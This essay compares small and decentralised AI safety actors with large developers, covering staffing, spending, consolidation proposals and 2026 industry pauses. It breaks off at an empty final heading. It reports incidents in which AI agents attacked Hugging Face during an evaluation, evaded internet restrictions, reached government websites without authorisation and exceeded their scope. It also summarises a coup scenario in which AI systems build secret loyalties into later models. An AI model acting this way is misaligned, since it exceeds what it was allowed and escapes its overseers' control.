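# Small and decentralised actors in AI safety compared with large institutions

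## The question and the actors

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A central part of the field is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Safety work includes researching these problems, putting the results into practice, and checking that this has been done. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models of their time. The small actors are the many individuals, academic groups, nonprofits and start-ups that have far less money and computing power.

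People who worry about AI risk disagree about which actors the world should rely on. Some want a few large institutions, which can afford the equipment and might be able to slow down together. Others want many independent ones, because a single institution can be wrong for a long time before anyone is able to correct it.

### Three questions

Much of this disagreement mixes together three separate questions: how many organisations should build frontier systems, how many should do safety research, and who should check the builders. Someone might want only one or two builders, because they think every extra competitor adds pressure to cut corners, and still want hundreds of research groups, because nobody knows which line of research will work. That person favours consolidation in building (one or a few large institutions carry out the activity) and dispersion in research (many independent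 actors carry it out, with none in charge).

Medicine already combines decentralised actors with large institutions. Many firms develop drugs and universities everywhere do the underlying science, but in most countries a single state agency decides whether a drug may go on sale.

The answers do affect one another, though. Researchers who want to study the newest model need access to it, and its builders control that access. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how AI safety might organise itself at scale, warns that if the United States ran AI development as a secret national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, it could restrict academic research and limit open-source collaboration. Choosing who builds AI would then also decide much of who can research it, probably without anyone having argued for that result.

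### Size and decentralisation

"Small" and "decentralised" are also often used together, but they mean different things. Size is a property of one organisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is small, with about thirty staff in 2025, but it has managers and a research plan like any other employer. Decentralisation describes how several actors relate to one another. For example, the independent researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks gather in online channels around a shared research programme, and nobody assigns them their tasks.

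Size and decentralisation are separate properties and can occur in any combination. Very large organisations currently build frontier AI systems, but no one directs them all, so the work is decentralised. University physics groups are small, but those that work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share one set of machines and have to agree on how to use them. Proposals to break up the largest AI developers therefore address a different concern from proposals to put someone in charge of them.

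Control within a company is another separate question. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that a majority of the seven co-founders will direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. The company has said that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. This is an argument about who should control Anthropic, and it could hold regardless of how many frontier developers there are.

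*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* distinguishes two kinds of centralisation. Scientists can share infrastructure while pursuing many different questions, as they do at CERN, or they can share a goal, as they did in the Human Genome Project. Governments set that project's goal of sequencing the human genome, and some biologists objected that so narrow a focus would stifle curiosity in their field. According to the essay, AI safety has neither shared infrastructure nor a shared goal, and would do best with both, provided the goal is broad enough to allow rival approaches.

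### The actors today

*Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates the computing power of leading developers and places five at the frontier as of late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The estimates are rough. DeepMind's computing power could have equalled anything from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of computing power. China has its own large developers, but its six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. All five frontier developers do at least some of their own safety work, and they can study their newest models months before anyone else sees them.

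Government institutes form a second group, which includes the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office, and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their payrolls are small compared with a developer's, but they have government backing, so they don't fit neatly among the small actors.

Universities house research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and they train most of the people other organisations hire. University and company work are often hard to separate. The database behind Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so one professor among many company authors is not enough.

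The actors also include nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research; start-ups, such as Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside models; and independent researchers, many of whom live on grants. METR is also a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its safety practices.

Smaller groups now seem able to work on more capable models than *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* suggests. The paper holds that a shortage of resources largely confines them to models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But some developers publish the weights (trained parameters) of their models, which anyone can then run, study or alter. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities matched the scores that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A small group can use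 such a model if it can pay for the machines to run it. The group cannot learn much from the weights about how the developer trained the model, or anything about systems that frontier developers have yet to release.

### How many people, and how much money

The number of people in AI safety depends heavily on who is counted. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Its definition includes policy work and advocacy.

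A September 2025 tally of organisations reaches a similar total. It lists 68 active technical organisations with about 620 full-time equivalents, and 45 non-technical ones (governance, policy, advocacy) with about 490. More than fifty of the technical organisations have ten people or fewer. The tally covers organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, so it leaves out academics who split their time between safety and ordinary machine learning. It also overcounts, because some of the broader ethics and policy institutes on the list have only a minority of staff working on the risks in question.

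Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate. He is "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment alone is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He bases this on his knowledge of the organisations and gives no breakdown. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which had not been published when he wrote.

The counts differ most for the frontier developers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, roughly estimated how many of their employees work on safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at about 373 people working on it full time, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally of September 2025 gave OpenAI 15 technical safety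 staff, and OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff thirteenfold in six months. The tally included only teams that, judging largely from published research, work full time on advancing technical safety, whereas the figure of 373 has no stated definition of safety and may well include people who apply known methods to products.

The choice matters for the dispute over large and small actors. In the tally, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic employ about 85 of the 620 technical staff, or 14%. Replacing those 85 with the 373 raises the large developers' share to about two fifths. The second figure is only a guide, because the two sources are half a year apart and measure different things. On both figures, most of the people work outside the large developers.

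OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its projected cash burn for 2026 is $45 billion, according to people familiar with the company's finances cited in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). Cash burn is spending minus income, so OpenAI's total spending must be considerably higher. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for computing power alone at roughly $50 billion for the year.

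More is known about Anthropic's finances because it had to disclose them to sell shares. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This spending then accelerated to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

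If each of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 tally cost $500,000 a year, which is surely too high an estimate for most nonprofits, the entire field would cost $550 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every five days in the third quarter.

The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because some of Anthropic's research spending pays for safety experiments. Outsiders cannot tell how much, since the company treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it. The difference in growth rates is harder to explain this way. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year, while Epoch AI finds that compute spending is now tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

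### Public goods and free-riding

The usual reason for expecting too little safety work comes from the economic idea of a public good. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be excluded. A street lamp is the standard example. My walking home by its light takes none of it from my neighbour, and there is no practical way to switch it off for him alone.

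Suppose ten households share a dark lane. A lamp costs £600 and is worth £100 to each household, so together they value it at £1,000 and ought to buy it. No household would buy it alone, because it would be paying £600 for £100 worth of light. If all ten split the bill, each pays £60 and comes out £40 ahead. But a household that pays nothing while the others cover its share comes out £100 ahead. That household is free-riding, which means it benefits from a public good and leaves others to pay for it. If enough households try to free-ride, the lane stays dark, although each would have preferred to pay its share and have the lamp.

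Suppose a research group publishes a reliable way to detect when a model conceals its aims from its developers. Every developer in the world can apply the method without using it up. A company that spent nothing on the research gains as much as one that spent millions, and it can use the money it saved to train a bigger model.

The fit is imperfect, for two reasons. Developers have a selfish motive to pay for some alignment work, because a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. They can also keep their findings secret, and a finding that others cannot use is not a public good. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes a "mounting wall of secrecy" around the work of the large laboratories. A lower chance of catastrophe is still a public good even if the methods behind it are secret, because nobody can exclude competitors from a safer world. Economists also distinguish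 public goods by whether their level depends on the sum of contributions, the lowest one or the highest one, and this greatly affects the value of an extra small contributor.

### What counts as a contribution

Defenders of small actors say these actors contribute meaningfully to AI safety, and sceptics doubt it. The two sides are often talking about different things.

In the weakest sense, a contribution is a finding that others use. This sense is the easiest to check, because researchers cite papers and build on published tools, and academics usually judge each other by it. A finding can do very well by this standard even if no developer ever applies it to a product.

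A stricter test is whether the work changed what a developer does. A routine evaluation might find nothing of scientific interest and still cause a company to delay a release, or a developer might adopt a training method that an outsider invented. These changes are harder to trace than citations because companies seldom explain all their reasons for a decision. A company may also have been about to make the same change anyway.

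The third sense is a lower chance of catastrophe, which is what most people in the field ultimately care about. Nobody can observe this directly, so any claim about it rests on an argument about what would have happened otherwise. Even work that passes the first two tests may turn out to raise the chance of catastrophe. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* remarks that efforts to understand AI systems at the large laboratories often advance capabilities as well, and the same can be true of research elsewhere. A technique that makes models more dependable may be widely cited and quickly adopted, but it may also lead companies to trust those models sooner with work that nobody can yet supervise.

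## The case for a few large institutions

Most arguments for consolidation start from competitive pressure, since companies that trust their models too soon often have a rival close behind them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the leading companies as being in a race where each wants, or claims to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake it. With fewer companies, or only one, that reason to hurry would weaken or disappear.

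### Room to slow down

Suppose a company needs three months to fix a fault in its best model. If it is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, it can fix the fault and still be first. If it is two months ahead, the rival will have the most capable model before the repair is finished, and the rival's safety standards will then matter more than its own. The company might reasonably conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, but its rival can reason the same way.

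Vipra and Korinek (2023) give the economic version of this argument in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argue that competition can push developers to skimp on safety research and release products early. A monopoly would therefore be preferable to "breakneck competition" if the developer holding it were responsible, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology.

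Vipra and Korinek also describe how a monopoly could make things worse. Monopoly profits can pay for larger training runs, and a dominant company can press its suppliers for cheaper chips. A company with enough of a lead to slow down could therefore use that lead to speed up instead. Vipra and Korinek don't say which effect is larger, and formal models of racing give conflicting results. They recommend keeping the market open to new entrants while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

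### Fewer sites and larger stakes

A small number of developers is also easier to monitor. An inspector could feasibly track every large training run at five companies, but not at five hundred. Having fewer laboratories makes theft easier to prevent too. If ten laboratories hold equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only the least protected one, and the defences of the other nine do not prevent the theft. The drawback of concentrating development at a single site is that anyone who breaks in can steal the most capable model.

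Another argument is that a larger company has more reason to prevent accidents because it bears more of the losses. Suppose an AI accident costs the whole industry £100 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. A company with 5% of the market loses £5 billion, while one with 90% loses £90 billion and has eighteen times as much reason to prevent the accident. Economists call this internalising the risk, and Vipra and Korinek list it as a possible benefit of concentration. The argument is strongest for medium-sized disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, however large the company was.

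### The argument for being at the frontier

Many people at the large developers believe that safety research requires the most capable models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people can.) Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the reasoning in more detail and gives it as a major reason for the company's existence.

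Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might only arise in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods also only work with large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow, since the models they worry about are future ones. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

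These are good reasons for safety researchers to use frontier models but weaker reasons to build them, because an outside group with full access to someone else's model could do much of the same work. Anthropic partly answered this by arguing that research isn't enough and that some organisation has to know how to put the results into real systems quickly. It also admitted that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

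By 2026 Anthropic was putting more weight on its influence over rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this works better for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

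In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also points out that Amodei admits the method works from second place. If so, the case for leading is only that the method works somewhat better from first place, and advocates of leading would have to show that this advantage justifies the extra speed.

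Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), weakens the 2023 argument in a different way, although he doesn't present it as a retreat. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too primitive to learn from, and compares studying them to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But if researchers have that much left to learn from existing models, they have less need for the next one. Amodei accepts this enough to want the whole industry to slow down, but he rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

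### Proposals for shared laboratories

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI". *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes it to one advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted an international laboratory on CERN's scale that had enough money for ambitious basic research and made its results public.

Others have since used the name for different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a centre that lends computing power to any large research project from one that trains frontier models, one that works on public goods such as clean energy, and one that studies only safety. Only the centre that trains frontier models would affect who builds them, and it would just add a sixth frontier developer unless governments also stopped the existing five.

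The safety centre would consolidate research but not build AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a version with its own computing power and engineers, which would recruit leading experts and get access to models through agreements with their developers. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be run by governments. The agreements are its weak point, because a developer could presumably refuse to sign one or offer access only to older models.

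Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further and propose a monopoly. Member states would ban everyone outside the consortium from training a model with more than a set amount of computing (they suggest 10²⁴ operations). Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would refuse anything larger, and members would check each other's enforcement. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) backs the same plan, because a global cap would let the consortium do its research without being in a race.

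The suggested limit is low by current standards. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Google DeepMind, with computing power equal to at least a million H100s, could do it in about 45 minutes. Enforcers would therefore have to watch everyone who can rent a thousand chips, many more actors than the five frontier developers. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that members would have to lower the limit as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train capable models, which would further increase the number of actors to watch.

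Researchers in the consortium would start with models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models, and if they failed, they would stop until new evidence or a breakthrough arrived. They would work in separate compartments, on machines with no connection to outside networks, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The consortium is close to the opposite of Marcus's open laboratory, although people sometimes discuss the two together.

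Although they advocate a single builder, Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that centralising safety research could be inefficient, and that a variety of groups would likely make faster progress. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure.

### National and global projects

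A single national project would need no treaty. A government would merge its country's leading laboratories or put them under one command, give them priority for chips and electricity, and guard them like a weapons programme. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can be kept secret, since the American military hid its nature from 1942 to 1946 while as many as 130,000 people worked on it. The secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union than against the public, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviets. That kind of leak would be the main security concern for a national AI project. The project would end the race between companies in one country, but other governments might well start their own in response.

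A global project would avoid that problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers one as a possible way out of a treaty that restricts AI development. The signatories would replace the competing companies with a shared project, decide how to balance progress and safety, and could impose new restrictions. The study warns that this would take perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member.

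*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that no one build advanced AI until its development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A coalition of states would prohibit large-scale training, inspect medium-scale training, restrict research into better training algorithms, and leave specialised systems such as self-driving cars alone. A state that joined would need much the same inspectors and chip controls as under MAGIC, but it would not have to trust a body it only partly controls to build advanced AI.

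### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter provides for a voluntary form of consolidation. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. One fewer project would then be racing in the final stage of development, when haste is most dangerous.

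OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, and it had strong commercial reasons to decide that no rival qualified. The promise also gives the leader no reason to slow down before others join it. Still, the promise is the only one of these plans that a single company could carry out without a new law or treaty.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now says in *Our principles* (April 2026) that power over AI should be spread among people rather than held by a handful of companies. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the new document does not mention stepping aside for another project. The old charter, which promised this, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. Altman does expect that OpenAI will at times have to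 work with governments and other developers before going further. In an essay at the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they want an industry in which many companies can succeed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

### What the large developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for handling increasingly capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

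The new rule closely fits the argument about margins because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead. It supports the claim that close competition erodes safety commitments, but it also counts against relying on several large developers to restrain themselves, which is roughly the current arrangement. A less charitable reading is that the company simply abandoned a promise once it looked burdensome.

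Anthropic did give up part of a lead in the same months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Advocates of consolidation would predict this of a leader with some margin over its rivals, though the estimate of the lead is Anthropic's own.

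OpenAI's pauses are harder for them to explain. In July a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report, says that before this second pause an agent had got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. By early December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

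OpenAI had a strong rival throughout, so a company doesn't need a wide lead to pause. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, which suggests that a company in a close race will stop more readily after an accident than in anticipation of one. The incidents also weaken the argument about security, because the agents escaped from one of the richest laboratories in the world. A defender of consolidation could fairly answer that fifty laboratories with equally capable agents would have had more escapes and fewer people able to investigate them.

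Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its given scope in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter commentary, treats the decision as a test of whether developers can govern themselves. The decision is decent evidence that a large developer can find a serious fault before its customers do. It is weaker evidence about racing, because any company has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market.

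Having only a few leading companies made it easier to start a conversation, since with fifty it would have been hard even to know whom to ask. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). After Amodei published his first essay on pacing that month, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

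Agreeing on an actual limit is harder. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 30 November OpenAI was still complaining that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company gave its September pause as an example and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So two and a half months after the chief executives agreed in public, each company was still largely deciding alone when to stop.

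Anthropic announced its own delay the same day. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is the year's best evidence that a large developer will slow down before an accident.

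Critics questioned whether the delay was real and whether it was long enough. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, saying the purpose was to better protect the model's weights from theft. False statements to investors are illegal, so the delay is unlikely to be invented, but outsiders still can't check the dates. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticises the length of the waiting period. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

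Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. His company, Anthropic, chose 14 days for itself and calls this an experiment that it may extend. The gap of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much caution Anthropic thinks is right but won't undertake alone. Some of the gap may reflect ordinary prudence about a new rule, but competition probably explains much of the rest.

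## The case for many independent developers

Competition limits what any one developer can do. A company with no rivals could keep its best models for itself, hide their faults or, at worst, use them to take power. People who want many developers consider this a bigger danger than racing, which may make developers less careful than they want to be. They also expect independent developers to make different mistakes and to catch some of each other's.

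### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 on the view that the world would be safer with many independent AI systems than with a few under corporate control. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) describes a dinner at which the founders discussed the two options. They chose many systems because they expected competing systems to keep each other in check. Musk, then a co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to let as many people as possible have it.

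Levy asked whether OpenAI would then be helping a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if a Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post from the following week, reprinted this exchange and attacked it. The post argued that if a careful team discovered how to build a very powerful AI and published its work while spending several years on tests, a careless team could skip the tests and finish first. The most careless developer would then set the pace. The post also objected that Altman took for granted that owners could control their AIs. Without that control, many AIs could not restrain one another on their owners' behalf. The post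 accepted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but argued that it would fail in a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to superhuman ability, because one system would be far ahead before any balance of power could form.

By 2 January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had accepted much of this. He wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released after he sued the company. In the same email, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat.

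The need for money also gave OpenAI a reason to be less open. In early 2017 its founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. They decided to create a for-profit company, which had much less reason to share its work with rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without explaining how it had trained the model, Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition. Speaking to The Verge, he instead emphasised that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he agreed that openness prevents power from concentrating among those who build AI, but thought publishing powerful future models would be irresponsible.

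The 2015 argument was for publishing models so that anyone can use them and for having several organisations that can build them. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models, but its leaders still favour having several developers. Musk used the same idea to justify founding xAI, telling an audience in 2023 that nobody should want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023).

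### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the second idea in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper considers how merging the leading projects of Western countries into one would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government could restrain separate companies without merging them. A merger would also end any "races to the top" on safety between the companies.

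A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips would speed up the merged project, and a larger lead would give it more time to pause for safety work. But China might pool its chips too. If the United States started a year ahead and both countries gained six months by pooling, the lead would still be a year and both would be moving faster. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if the lead allowed it.

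A merged project would have more money for security and fewer systems to defend, but it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses depend on the total number of staff and buildings rather than the number of companies, so a large enough project could be more exposed than several small ones. The government could also provide strong security for several separate companies. Forethought thinks merging would make theft harder but more tempting, and doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

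The paper argues more confidently that merging developers into one project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any single company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. No competitor would force it to sell good products cheaply, so the public would probably get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also work more closely with the government. A president can supervise one project much more closely than five, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

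Forethought thinks the effect of centralising is very unclear, but its best guess is that it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on how likely other disasters are. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still want a merger. Forethought also thought it feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but President Trump's later rejection of a slowdown makes that look less likely. The analysis compares one project with several, so it does not show whether fifty developers would be better than five.

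### Coups, and checks on a single project

A coup is the most extreme form of concentrated power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and either can refuse. A leader who could replace these people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent.

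A head of state might openly secure the loyalty of military robots by insisting that they obey the commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could do it secretly, by replacing his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then ordering those systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until the company sold a model to the army. A few people with sole use of AI that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion or weapons design might not need to place anything inside the army to seize power.

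Rivals would make each of these plans harder to carry out. A competitor with equally good models is more likely to detect a secret loyalty, and also keeps any one developer from having sole use of the best hacking tools. The study therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

According to the study, which is about AI far more capable than anything that existed when it was published, the risk would be serious even with several companies. It depends on how far apart their capabilities are. If one company can improve its models much faster than the others, the others may be unable to detect what it has done, however many there are. Forethought also expects the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rise, so refusing to merge them might not be enough to preserve the balance.

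Supporters of a single project can reply that it could have checks and balances. A law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and require it to publish its risk assessments. Private firms could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought answers that these protections would depend on policy. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to a rival, but a project without rivals can drop a rule as soon as the government lets it. Forethought asks what specifically would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and says it has seen no plan that is nearly robust enough.

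The objection is mainly to a project under one government. The members of a multinational consortium such as MAGIC would have strong reasons to stop each other from capturing it. Forethought also suggests a compromise, in which a central project only trains and safety-tests models and must share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies.

### Access to the full model

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that safety rules could create a dangerous imbalance of power. He points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. If the law demands such a guarantee, developers will keep the model to themselves and sell a restricted service, such as a chatbot. Their own staff will still be able to retrain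 the full model, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, so the developers' advantage will grow. Everyone else who wants power will have a reason to steal the model or take over the organisation that holds it.

Howard thinks licensing would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission to match the leading companies. He would rather regulate how people use AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect likely targets such as machines that print DNA. He reasons that developing a model is not harmful in itself, because it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

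However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, without any customer asking them to. Howard could answer that an evaluation is a kind of use. But regulators would then have to supervise what companies do inside their own laboratories, which is close to the regulation of development he opposes.

Howard's worry about unequal access has held up better. Anthropic held back Mythos out of caution, but this also meant that for four months it had a powerful model that the public could not use. Cost has become a bigger barrier since Howard wrote. He assumed that a large company could train its own model for about $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly a hundred times that on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so few organisations could compete at the frontier even without a licensing system.

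Smaller developers can serve people whom the largest ones neglect. An essay from the think tank Chatham House cites BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that more than 1,000 researchers helped build. It was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, then two years old, and worked in 46 languages. But a choice of suppliers protects users only if they can switch. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) therefore proposes letting people move their accumulated data from one AI provider to another, as they can with a phone number.

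### Defence and resilience

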